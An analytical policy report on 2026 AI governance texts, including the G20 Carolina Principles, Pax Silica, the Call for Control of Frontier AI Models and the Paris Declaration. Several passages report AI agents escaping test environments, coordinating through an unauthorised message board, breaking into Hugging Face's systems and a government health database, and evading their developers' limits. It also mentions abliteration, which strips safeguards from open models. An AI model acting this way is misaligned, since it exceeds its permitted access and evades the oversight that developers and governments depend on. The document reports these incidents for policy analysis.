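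The first priority is "pro-innovation regulation". Signatories support policies that advance technology and attract investment, and aim for a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies, workers and citizens can "test, deploy, and scale secure and trusted AI ecosystems". The passage presents testing as something builders should be free to do, and does not provide for a government or an independent expert to test a product before its public release.

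Under the second priority, cooperation, signatories plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips. They will also explore ways to "jointly export our AI stack" to partner countries. An AI stack is the full set of layers an AI service needs, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Few of the 35 signatories could supply more than one or two layers, so it is unclear whether most would contribute to the exports or mainly buy them.

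Under the third priority, private industry, signatories seek easier flows of venture capital across borders, investment in data centres, wider access to computing power and innovation in "trusted AI models", both open and closed. This priority could support a country that wants to adapt freely available models to its own languages, although the statement sets aside no money for any of these aims.

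At the signing of the statement, Helberg said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", The National reported. The statement itself does not criticize restriction, new regulators or rules against hypothetical harms. A signatory that passed a strict AI law would be ignoring the spirit of the first priority, but it could plausibly argue that clear rules attract investment.

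The text does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "harm", and it does not mention human rights, privacy or discrimination. In the closing paragraph, the signatories list their shared values as entrepreneurship, innovation and the rule of law, whereas the OECD's adherents had agreed in 2019 on human rights and democratic values. Asked about the dangers of AI at the same event, Helberg said that the administration viewed them "in a practical way", as threats to infrastructure and cybersecurity. Governments that signed have not renounced their earlier commitments on rights or frontier risks.

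### The Carolina Principles

The United States held the G20 presidency in 2026 and used it to reach governments that would never join Pax Silica, including China's and Russia's. Ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. When the meeting ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that every G20 member had endorsed the Carolina Principles.

Only Lutnick's statement supports the claim of unanimity. The document is issued in the name of "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill" and lists no names. The wording may be limited to ministers who attended because Trump had said in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit.

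The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) has 24 clauses in three parts, which follow a technology from the laboratory to the market. None mentions AI; they cover "emerging technologies", so they would apply equally to quantum computers or gene editing. Kratsios defended this approach at the meeting, arguing that policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy problem".

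The first part's seven clauses concern research. Governments aim to fund basic science in ways that draw in private investors, combine public and private finance, support shared research facilities and data, and cut paperwork for grants. They would consult companies and universities on priorities and help publicly funded inventions reach the market. One unusual clause encourages them to preserve and share what they learned from discontinued projects. Few governments would object to any of this, though poorer ones may struggle to pay for it.

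The second part covers trials and early sales. Governments aim to loosen rules for supervised trials, provide test facilities, pay for results where ordinary grants don't work, and buy new products to create a first market. They would also use trial data when revising regulation. The third part covers wide adoption, and most of its clauses concern regulation. The table lists the clauses from both parts that relate most directly to how governments make and apply rules.

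| Clause | What governments aim to do | Room left to them |
|---|---|---|
| II.1 | Offer regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) and exemptions from selected provisions | Only "where appropriate", with suitable risk management |
| II.5 | Speed up permits for pilot projects | The reason given is that supervised settings carry lower risk, so unsupervised projects have a weaker claim |
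| III.1 | Apply existing rules for each sector to new technologies | "Where appropriate" |
| III.2 | Focus new regulation on novel problems that existing law cannot adequately address | Each government judges what is novel and what is adequate |
| III.3 | Rely on existing legal frameworks and keep the rules clear and stable | "Where possible"; regulators get flexibility where the fit is poor |
| III.4 | Promote standards that specify a result and leave the technical method open | Risks and opportunities may both be weighed |
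| III.5 | Update rules that no longer suit the technology in use | An update could tighten rules as well as loosen them |
| III.6 | Consider what society loses when adoption is late or never happens | "Among other factors" |

The remaining clauses of the third part cover infrastructure, training and voluntary international cooperation.

Clause III.6 comes closest to favoring release over delay. Regulators often count the harm from a bad product more readily than the harm from delaying a good one, and the clause corrects for that. But no matching clause covers accidents or irreversible damage. A government that followed the principles literally would have to consider these under "other factors" or under III.4's reference to risk.

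#### What the ministers did and did not discourage

Press accounts overstate the principles by including two points that are not in the published text. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, a Bloomberg report, said the principles call on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) added that they favour rules on demonstrated harms over rules on hypothetical risks.

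Both positions came from people around the meeting. A White House official had told Reuters that the United States would press G20 members not to set up new organisations to oversee AI development, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, urged governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" and leave hypothetical harm alone. The United States may have asked for more than it got, or reporters may have relied on officials' descriptions of the deal. Either way, a G20 government that sets up an AI regulator next year will not have broken the Carolina Principles, although American officials may well claim that it has.

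The principles don't mention safety. The nearest equivalents are the adjectives "secure", "reliable" and "trustworthy". The G20 ministers also issued a longer statement, divided into six "pillars", which refers to AI by name. In it they describe the principles as a way to maximise benefits "while protecting our peoples from risks", and support "sector-specific, risk-based approaches". The word "safety" appears only once in the statement, in a list of data that AI could help officials compare across countries.

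The same chapter contains the clearest statement of the American view, with ministers affirming that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs" through free competition. This works reasonably well for qualities customers can judge, such as speed or price, but less well for whether a model will help with a cyberattack, because the people harmed are usually not the ones who chose the model.

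Other parts of the statement also reflect American trade interests. Ministers want to address involuntary technology transfer and "unnecessary" requirements to store data inside a country. They mostly accepted their differences on copyright, noting that some members rely on prior consent from authors and others on exceptions. They "acknowledge" the G20 AI Principles of 2019, so the older list of values still stands, but with less prominence. An accompanying text on skills, the AI Prosperity Objectives, also refers to the 2019 principles in the version published by the G20 Research Group.

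Both the principles and the statement include a sovereignty clause, in which ministers call on members "to develop their own policies" while taking part in international discussions. The clause suits the US administration, which rejects global governance of AI. It also protects governments that want to regulate AI more than the United States would like, which may be one reason the EU could sign.

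### Are existing regulators enough?

The administration's case against a new AI regulator starts with the many laws that already apply to AI. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump on AI, told the G20 ministers that "a thicket of laws" already covered it, and opposed a new regulator. The Carolina Principles add that sectoral regulators have expertise in their fields, enforcement tools and an understanding of the risks in context. A medicines agency, for example, knows how a wrong diagnosis can harm a patient, whether a doctor or a model makes it. A new AI agency would have to learn this, and companies might have to follow different rules from two authorities. Kratsios also credits "flexible policy frameworks" with attracting the investment behind American AI.

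This argument is good for most uses of AI but weaker for frontier models, which can cause harm before anyone uses them in a particular sector. Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026) described a recent hack in which a rogue OpenAI agent compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. No banking or health regulator was obviously responsible for preventing that. TechRepublic similarly objected that the consensus shifts the burden to agencies poorly equipped for autonomous systems.

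Some of the doubts came from speakers at the meeting. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called on the G20 to set up safety tests for AI systems. The EU had just endorsed the principles, and Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, welcomed innovation, but she also said that governments should prepare together for attacks by rogue models.

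The debate also involves commercial interests. Nearly all of the world's biggest AI companies are American, and federal testing requirements could delay their products and cut their profits. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought competition from freely downloadable Chinese models had made the administration more eager to keep other countries "within the American tech ecosystem". These interests don't make the argument for relying on existing regulators wrong, but governments that hear it have reason to check whether it holds for their own agencies, since a country gains little from relying on sectoral regulators that are weak or understaffed.

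### The policy at home

The Trump administration's domestic policy was once similar to its advice to other governments. In January 2025 Trump ordered officials to end the Biden administration's measures on advanced AI, and the Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing unnecessary regulatory barriers. But *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) described two directives of June 2026 as a turn towards caution.

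Under the executive order of 2 June, the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, decides when a system is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then voluntarily submit these models for independent review before public release, so there is time to fix any flaws. The order also calls for a clearinghouse through which government and industry would find and fix software vulnerabilities. Four days later, a presidential memorandum required rigorous testing of the AI systems used across the national security agencies.

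Klare traced the change partly to evidence that advanced models had evaded the limits their programmers set. Another cause was Claude Mythos, a model by the American company Anthropic that proved very good at finding flaws in existing computer code, a skill attackers could use. A dispute over whether Anthropic could limit the military's use of its models also played a part. The memorandum lets the government drop suppliers that repeatedly act against its policy.

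A compulsory restriction soon followed the voluntary system. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including people inside the United States. The restriction also applied to citizens of close European allies. It was still in force when Helberg gathered 35 governments to sign a statement about wider access to AI. A State Department representative told The National that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive".

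The models came back on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, even though the executive order disclaims one. Outsiders can't easily check this because the White House has not published its finalised framework for reviewing models.

#### The Joint Commitment

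On 29 September, four weeks after telling the G20 to regulate lightly, Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Duball summarised in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, meaning how reliably the models act as their developers intend. Staff who oversee the models should have enough authority to stop them from hacking into other systems. Outside evaluators would assess these controls, and an independent committee of each company's board would review internal progress reports.

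Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters it was only a start. The promise of outside assessment goes beyond self-supervision, but its value depends on who picks the evaluators and whether they can publish unfavorable findings. Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thought the whole approach inadequate and argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

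Under the Joint Commitment, as under the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024, firms supervise themselves and accept some outside scrutiny. It covers only six companies. It gives foreign governments no role and no right to see evaluators' findings on a model's safety.

By the autumn of 2026, the United States had arranged for its own security agencies to examine frontier models and for its companies to accept outside audits, while the texts it asked other governments to agree to concentrated on growth. One possible justification for the difference is that most countries have no frontier developer, so a pre-release review in each of them might duplicate the American one and delay useful products. But other governments would then have to trust a review whose rules they cannot read and whose results they may never see.

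### Who speaks for the administration?

Foreign officials also had to work out which part of the U.S. government to listen to. Axios reported from Chapel Hill that the Commerce Department and OSTP were competing for control of AI policy. Commerce has most of the legal powers. It runs both the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, and the bureau that administers export controls. One source dismissed OSTP as a shop of "thinkers". Kratsios led the first day of the meeting and Lutnick led the second. Sources disagreed about whether poor coordination had kept Elon Musk from attending in person.

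The White House called the report "fake news", and Kratsios told reporters, "We're one team." The evidence for a split is weak, because it comes largely from anonymous sources and concerns scheduling, status and whether to mention data centres in public. It doesn't show that the two offices disagreed about what to ask of other countries.

In September the administration was still debating a replacement for the Biden-era rule on exports of advanced chips and models, which will affect how much access partners get. It was also debating whether to create a new AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Creating one would be roughly what US officials urged the G20 not to do.

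### The leaders' summit in December

The Carolina Principles will next go to the G20's leaders, who meet on 14 and 15 December 2026 at Trump's golf club in Doral, Florida. The plan announced in September was for the leaders to adopt them formally. Adoption would give the principles more political weight but would not make them binding.

The wording will show how much support the principles have. A reluctant government could ask the leaders only to take note of some clauses, as G20 ministers did with part of their 2019 AI principles. Leaders could also add a sentence on frontier risks, which Virkkunen's remarks suggest the EU might want. China's position is less clear, because it accepted the principles in September, the same week that a social media account linked to its state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety limits to assert control over AI.

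## What have other allied governments agreed on frontier AI safety?

In the autumn of 2026, US allies signed two nonbinding texts on the risks of frontier models without the United States. In the first, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, national leaders ask for mandatory testing and raise the idea of a new international body. AI companies also signed the second, the Paris Declaration, which goes into more detail on evaluation, shutdown and incident reporting. American officials attended some of the discussion, at a UN Security Council meeting in September and at the Paris meeting in November.

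The G7 also met on AI earlier in 2026, in Evian, France. The Paris signatories later credited that meeting with helping lay the groundwork for cooperation, but did not mention any decision made there. G7 members did not act as a bloc afterwards. Canada signed both the Call and the Paris Declaration, Germany signed only the Call, and Britain, France and Japan signed only the Paris Declaration. Italy and the United States signed neither.

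### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026. The Call lists leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission.

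Published counts of the signatories differ slightly. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave 21 countries plus the Commission. Another country may have joined in between, or the higher figure may count Finland twice, since its president and prime minister both signed.

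No Latin American government is on the launch list, although the Call remains open for endorsement. At least one Latin American minister agrees with much of it. On the day of the launch, Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, published *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* with Finlay (2026). They argued that developers should release new AI systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, and should publish their safety protocols. This is close to what the Call asks of companies, so Costa Rica's absence is only weak evidence that its government objects to the content.

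The Call cites recent cases in which AI systems got around test safeguards and broke into real-world systems. The leaders who signed it want AI to remain under human control, and they make separate requests of companies, governments and United Nations members.

The Call asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. "Mandatory" is a stronger word than governments used at Bletchley or Seoul, but the leaders do not promise to pass laws. If testing is mandatory only under a company's own protocol, the company can change the protocol. A government that wants to legislate could still cite the Call in support.

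The Call asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The request for access is probably the most useful one for countries without an institute of their own, although the Call includes no money for it.

The Call says UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. The leaders did not define the thresholds or say who would measure them. They also did not propose that the institution license models or stop a release. A signatory could satisfy this part of the Call by discussing the idea and deciding against it.

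According to La Nación's *¿Un mecanismo global para frenar los riesgos de la inteligencia artificial?*, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked member states to create a mechanism for AI risks within a year. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. He welcomed world leaders' calls for coordination but thought the situation urgent enough to need practical solutions.

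The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the Call when Stanciuc reported on it. American and Chinese companies build most frontier models. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency. He may have preferred not to sign a text that Washington was unlikely to accept, but he did not give that as a reason.

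### The Security Council meeting

France held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September 2026 and called a ministerial briefing on AI for 23 September. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that AI was making it easier to obtain knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security that has both peaceful and harmful uses. On that view, frontier models fall within the Council's responsibility for international peace.

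Recent incidents gave the meeting some urgency. The July attack on Hugging Face involved a group of OpenAI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents had escaped their test environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also accessed a government database of health statistics.

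Four people from outside government briefed the UN Security Council: Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he also wanted governments to license frontier AI.

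The company heads also asked for international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems for states to assess frontier models. Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

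The US government was less enthusiastic. Kratsios, its representative at the meeting, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, according to 尚 and 谭's (2026) report for the Chinese state news agency, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*.

The other permanent members disagreed about how much to do internationally. France's foreign minister urged countries to write rules together within the UN, and Britain's foreign secretary argued that people would get the full benefits of AI only if it was regulated. China's ambassador called for equal attention to development and security. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide its own controls, which is closer to the American position than to the French one.

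The meeting was a briefing, so no government had to accept or reject a text. It helps explain why the United States might stay out of the Call, since Kratsios's warning applies directly to a new institution that sets standards. But the United States does not oppose every international arrangement on AI safety. The Center on International Cooperation also noted a narrow US-China deal on AI incidents.

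### The Paris Declaration

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Declaration on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. Around fifty people took part, many by video. The French presidency published the text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Dutch government calls it a declaration.

The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments, ten companies and four civil-society supporters, including Bengio's organisation LawZero. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, has nine of each:

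- Governments: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone
- Companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia

Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone are the additions. The Japanese company Sakana AI is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one, and neither government explained why. The wording also differs slightly, as the Dutch text, unlike the Canadian one, includes verification among the areas that need quick results.

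#### Evaluation and risk management

In the first of three commitments, policymakers, researchers and developers say they "are committed to establishing a common framework" for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They single out the dangers of misuse, especially for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of models becoming more autonomous or pursuing aims their developers did not intend.

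The signatories commit to building a framework but set no deadline and put no body in charge of drafting it. Common technical standards and test methods would support the framework. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could be valuable to a government that cannot test a frontier model itself. The repository could include stress test results and protocols for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The signatories did not set a minimum that everyone must publish.

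#### Accountability, outside evaluation and shutdown

The declaration's most demanding sentence is in the second commitment, where all signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised. Those authorities would supervise compliance, and independent third parties would evaluate it. France, Finland and the Netherlands have the EU's AI Act to enforce, but a government without comparable rules would first have to write some or recognise someone else's.

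A later passage on developers is more cautious about outside evaluation. Companies commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping with existing practices. These qualifiers could make it difficult for an evaluator to get deeper access than a company normally gives.

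The promise on shutdown is firmer. Developers commit to having fail-safe mechanisms that can restrict, pause or shut down the models under their control, including during training and internal use. Covering those stages is important because a model can do damage before its release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. But the signatories did not agree on when a company must use these mechanisms. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) noted the lack of shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks force.

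Developers also cannot shut down other people's copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. They only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove the safeguards from such models, for example through abliteration, which suppresses a model's tendency to refuse requests. They also want to preserve the benefits of open models for research. Mistral and Hugging Face depend heavily on open models, so stronger wording might have meant fewer signatories.

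Policymakers "recognize the need" for laws that make clear who is legally liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, but they do not promise to pass such laws. Companies similarly recognize the importance of continuous risk management, real-time monitoring and protection for internal researchers, though they are "committed to working on" a clear governance structure with independent oversight.

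#### Incident reporting and early warning

In the third commitment, the signatories say they are "committed to" information sharing, reporting and early warning. They call rapid alert systems essential for containing failures that spread from one system to another. They use much weaker language for specific measures, saying they "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements, agreeing on how to classify incidents and sharing timely information about serious ones, including warning signs that appear before any serious harm.

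The governments also recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" and what it might cover, but they have not yet decided to create a joint reporting system. Under the declaration, a company that discovers a dangerous failure has no common form to complete and no deadline to meet, although national law may require a form and set a deadline.

Policymakers commit to offer secure and confidential channels for employees and others to raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Governments may need new laws to keep this promise, because a confidential channel does not by itself stop an employer from suing or dismissing a whistleblower.

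#### Who stayed out

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting, but the United States did not sign the Paris Declaration and gave no public reason. Kratsios's objection to global governance may explain the decision, though it applies less to the Declaration than to the Call, because the Declaration leaves standards to national authorities and does not propose a new institution. But the signatories name the Call among the efforts they are building on, which could have made the text harder for the United States to accept.

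Google and Meta did not sign either. Both had signed the Joint Commitment at the White House six weeks earlier, as had Anthropic and OpenAI, so only two of that agreement's six companies also made promises in Paris. No Chinese company is on the list.

No Latin American government signed, and none has given a reason. The Canadian government described the text as open to new endorsements, but by early December there was no public sign of one from Latin America. Sierra Leone's signature suggests that a country can join without a frontier developer or a seat in the G7 or G20. Some signatories have continued to work together in smaller groups. Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway published the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers AI security, international governance, computing power and defence.

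### The network of evaluation institutes

The Paris signatories expect some of the technical work to go through the network of evaluation institutes founded in San Francisco in 2024. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its new name drops the word "safety", as the American institute's did.

The network is meant to help institutes test models in comparable ways, partly through joint tests. The Paris signatories "recognize the role" it can play in making methods and results more comparable and making them accessible to countries in different regions. They did not give it money or new powers, so national authorities can still ignore its findings.

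Counting von der Leyen's signature as the EU's, only South Korea and the United States among the network's ten founding members have signed neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration. The network is therefore a useful place for American experts to work with their counterparts on testing, even when the US government rejects the accompanying political text.

The Paris Declaration does not explain how a new country could join the network. A government would probably need a public body with staff who can run evaluations, since the network links such bodies. Kenya's membership suggests that this body need not be large at first. If the signatories build the repository planned in Paris, a country could also begin by using its methods and results.

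Money is another obstacle. In their proposals for the UN, Bogantes Zamora and Finlay asked for a dedicated trust fund so that poorer governments, researchers and civil-society groups could attend international discussions on AI. A small Latin American testing body would face similar costs if it joined the network. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay also proposed that a few countries run regulatory sandboxes across borders and publish what they learn.

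### Can a government support both sets of texts?

The table shows fifteen allied signatories, counting the EU as one, that have endorsed at least one US-led text and one of the safety texts. It treats Pax Silica membership as support for the US-led project, except for Estonia, which signed the AI Opportunity Statement as an observer. The entries for the Carolina Principles rely on the US commerce secretary's statement that every G20 member endorsed them.

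| Signatory | US-led texts | Safety texts |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Pax Silica, San Francisco Declaration, Carolina Principles | Call |
| Britain | Pax Silica, San Francisco Declaration, Carolina Principles | Paris |
| Canada | Carolina Principles | Call, Paris |
| Estonia | AI Opportunity Statement | Call |
| EU | Pax Silica, Carolina Principles | Call |
| Finland | Pax Silica | Call, Paris |
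| France | Carolina Principles | Paris |
| Germany | Pax Silica, Carolina Principles | Call |
| Japan | Pax Silica, San Francisco Declaration, Carolina Principles | Paris |
| Kazakhstan | Pax Silica | Call |
| Netherlands | Pax Silica | Call, Paris |
| Norway | Pax Silica | Call, Paris |
| Singapore | Pax Silica, San Francisco Declaration | Call |
| Türkiye | Carolina Principles | Call |
| United Arab Emirates | Pax Silica, San Francisco Declaration | Call |

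*UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists nine governments that signed the declaration with the United States on 15 November. Five of them, including some of Washington's closest partners, had already signed the Call or the Paris Declaration. Britain and Japan had done so less than a week before. But none of the five Latin American members of Pax Silica (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama) is on the published lists of signatories for either safety text.

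The wording of the two sets is mostly compatible. The Carolina Principles direct new regulation towards novel problems that existing law cannot adequately address, and loss of control over a frontier model could well be one. A government could leave banks and hospitals to their existing regulators and still require tests of the most capable models. The Paris signatories want a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework" and describe their goal as safe adoption, which is close to what American officials say they want.

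The two sets of texts are in more tension over speed. Testing before release takes time, and the Carolina Principles ask governments to consider the downsides of late adoption. The texts do not contradict each other, because a government can consider those downsides and still decide that a particular model should wait. But when a test is slow or its result is unclear, the government will have to choose between waiting and going ahead.

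Publishing test results could also conflict with protecting sensitive technology, the main concern of the San Francisco Declaration. The Paris text allows for this by limiting publication to non-sensitive findings. Governments may still disagree about what is sensitive. For example, a detailed account of how a model found a software flaw could help both other testers and attackers.

The Call's proposal for an international institution is the hardest part to reconcile with US policy. The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected such an institution, which would need American cooperation to verify much about American models. However, none of the US-led texts forbids one, and the Call's signatories agreed only to explore the idea.

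Access to those models is a more immediate problem. The US export restriction of June 2026 would presumably have stopped an allied institute from testing Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic has since promised in Paris to support independent evaluation, but it could not keep that promise for foreign evaluators if the US government imposed the same restriction again.

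## How has the United States brought Latin American governments in, and on what terms?

Six Latin American governments had joined Pax Silica by the end of October 2026, but none is on the published lists of signatories for the Call or the Paris Declaration. American officials have also approached the region through the OAS, standards training, an export programme and trade talks. The terms range from two days of an official's time for a standards workshop to a trade agreement that may limit what a country's legislature can later require of American companies.

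### A regional framework at the OAS

In its last weeks, the Biden administration supported a plan for AI policy across the hemisphere. Science ministers and other senior officials from OAS countries, including Caribbean ones, met in Washington on 12 and 13 December 2024 and adopted a declaration and a plan of action on AI. More than 150 people took part, among them technology executives and academics, according to the OAS (2024).

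The full declaration is the OAS's *Towards the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Deployment of AI* (2024). Its title repeats the wording of a US-led resolution that the UN General Assembly had adopted nine months earlier. The ministers acknowledged that there was "no coordinated hemispheric effort" to use AI responsibly for development. They committed to define and carry out an inter-American AI agenda that would foster innovation and protect human rights. Most of their other resolutions use softer verbs, such as "urge", "recommend" and "encourage".

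The most practical idea was to develop model governance frameworks, which are sample rules that experts draft and each country can copy or adapt. The OAS has done this before, for example with its model law on access to public information. A model has no legal force until a government adopts it, but it can save a small ministry a lot of drafting. Ecuador, Guatemala and Paraguay, which are not members of the OECD or the G20, could also take part.

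The ministers set up two working groups under the Inter-American Committee on Science and Technology. One would deal with governance, regulatory and institutional models for AI, and the other with a framework for regional cooperation. The declaration also covers training for policymakers and research at existing OAS centres, including Chile's national AI centre and a robotics centre in Barranquilla, Colombia. The ministers did not create a fund for this work, and member states would contribute according to their available resources.

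The United States offered a grant of more than $1.1 million for a project called "Developing an Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework for the Americas" (U.S. Mission to the OAS, 2024). The OAS secretariat for development would run the project and bring together governments, companies and academics. Its head, Kim Osborne, called a model regulatory framework "a centerpiece of this initiative". The grant was spread across more than thirty countries, so it could pay for experts, meetings and drafts, but not for laboratories to test AI models.

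American diplomats asked for little in return. Governments did not have to buy American products or avoid Chinese ones. The mission's stated aims were innovation, responsible and rights-respecting use of AI, and closer regional cooperation. The United States presumably also hoped to gain influence, since a country that pays for a model law usually has some say in its contents.

Trump returned to office less than six weeks after the project's launch. On his first day he paused foreign development aid for a 90-day review, including money sent through international organisations, and three days later he ordered an end to Biden's measures on advanced AI. Neither order mentioned the OAS project, but a regional model for regulating AI was a poor fit for an administration that would soon tell other governments to regulate less. The December 2024 announcements are good evidence of what the OAS and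 the United States planned, but they are not evidence that the OAS finished the framework or received the whole grant.

The ministers' declaration depended less on American money than the project did. The working groups belong to the OAS, and member states can take part in them without US funding. The groups may still have been harmed indirectly, because the United States is the organisation's largest contributor.

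### The standards workshops

Under Trump, American officials kept working with the region on technical standards, the detailed specifications used to check a product or process. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that coordinates U.S. standards work, held two workshops for Latin America in the first half of 2026, and State Department officials spoke at both.

The first took place in Santo Domingo, Dominican Republic, on 25 and 26 February. ANSI's *Advanced Capacity Training Workshop on International AI Standardization for Latin America* (2026) names three speakers: a US embassy official, a State Department specialist on standards for new technologies, and Kimberly Lucy, a director of standards at Microsoft. It lists Lucy as the speaker for four sessions, including one on cooperation with allies and partners and another on the economic benefits of taking part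 in standards work.

Much of the Santo Domingo agenda concerned SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee that writes international AI standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. Countries can join the committee as observers, who may comment on drafts, or as participating members, who must vote on them. In one session, Brazil and the Dominican Republic were to describe their move from observer to participating member. In another, participants discussed how to adopt international standards in domestic policies and laws.

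The second workshop, in Mexico City on 13 and 14 May, was aimed at national standards bodies. The agenda, ANSI's *Training to support NSBs in LATAM readiness for AI standards development* (2026), includes sessions on SC 42 by the chair of the American committee that follows its work. Other sessions covered UL 3115, a document by the American safety organisation UL on the safety of AI-based products. Two UL bodies supplied speakers, one that writes standards and another, UL Solutions, that sells testing and certification. On the second day, participants split into groups to draft action plans for their countries or subregions.

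Every speaker named on the two agendas worked for the US government or for an American company, trade association or standards body. The training can still be useful, since Lucy helps draft the international standards she was teaching and few Latin American agencies have staff with comparable experience. But Microsoft and UL Solutions both benefit if a country bases its rules on standards they already know or sell services for. A regulator might want to hear from a consumer group or a European standards body before adopting those standards.

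The workshops offered the prospect of an equal vote, which the political declarations do not. Each participating member of SC 42 has one vote on drafts, so a Dominican delegation formally counts for as much as an American one. Participation takes staff time because drafts are long and technical and meetings are frequent. A standards body that joins without experts to read the drafts gains little from its vote. Large American companies can pay people to do this work full time.

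Neither agenda has a session on testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities or loss of control. Their subject matter is closer to management systems, product safety and electrical equipment. A standards body that followed the training could help its country check an AI medical device or an industrial robot, but would still depend on others to judge whether a new frontier model could help with a cyberattack.

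Attending the two workshops also did not imply support for the Carolina Principles or Pax Silica. Neither appears in the agendas, and a government could send staff to both without endorsing any American text.

### The American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration's main commercial offer is the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025. Under the order, the Commerce Department invites groups of American companies to propose "full-stack" packages for sale abroad. A package must include chips and data-centre equipment, systems for preparing data, AI models, security measures, and applications for uses such as health, education or farming. The companies name the countries they want to sell to and the federal help they need, which can include loans, guarantees, investment and insurance against political risk.

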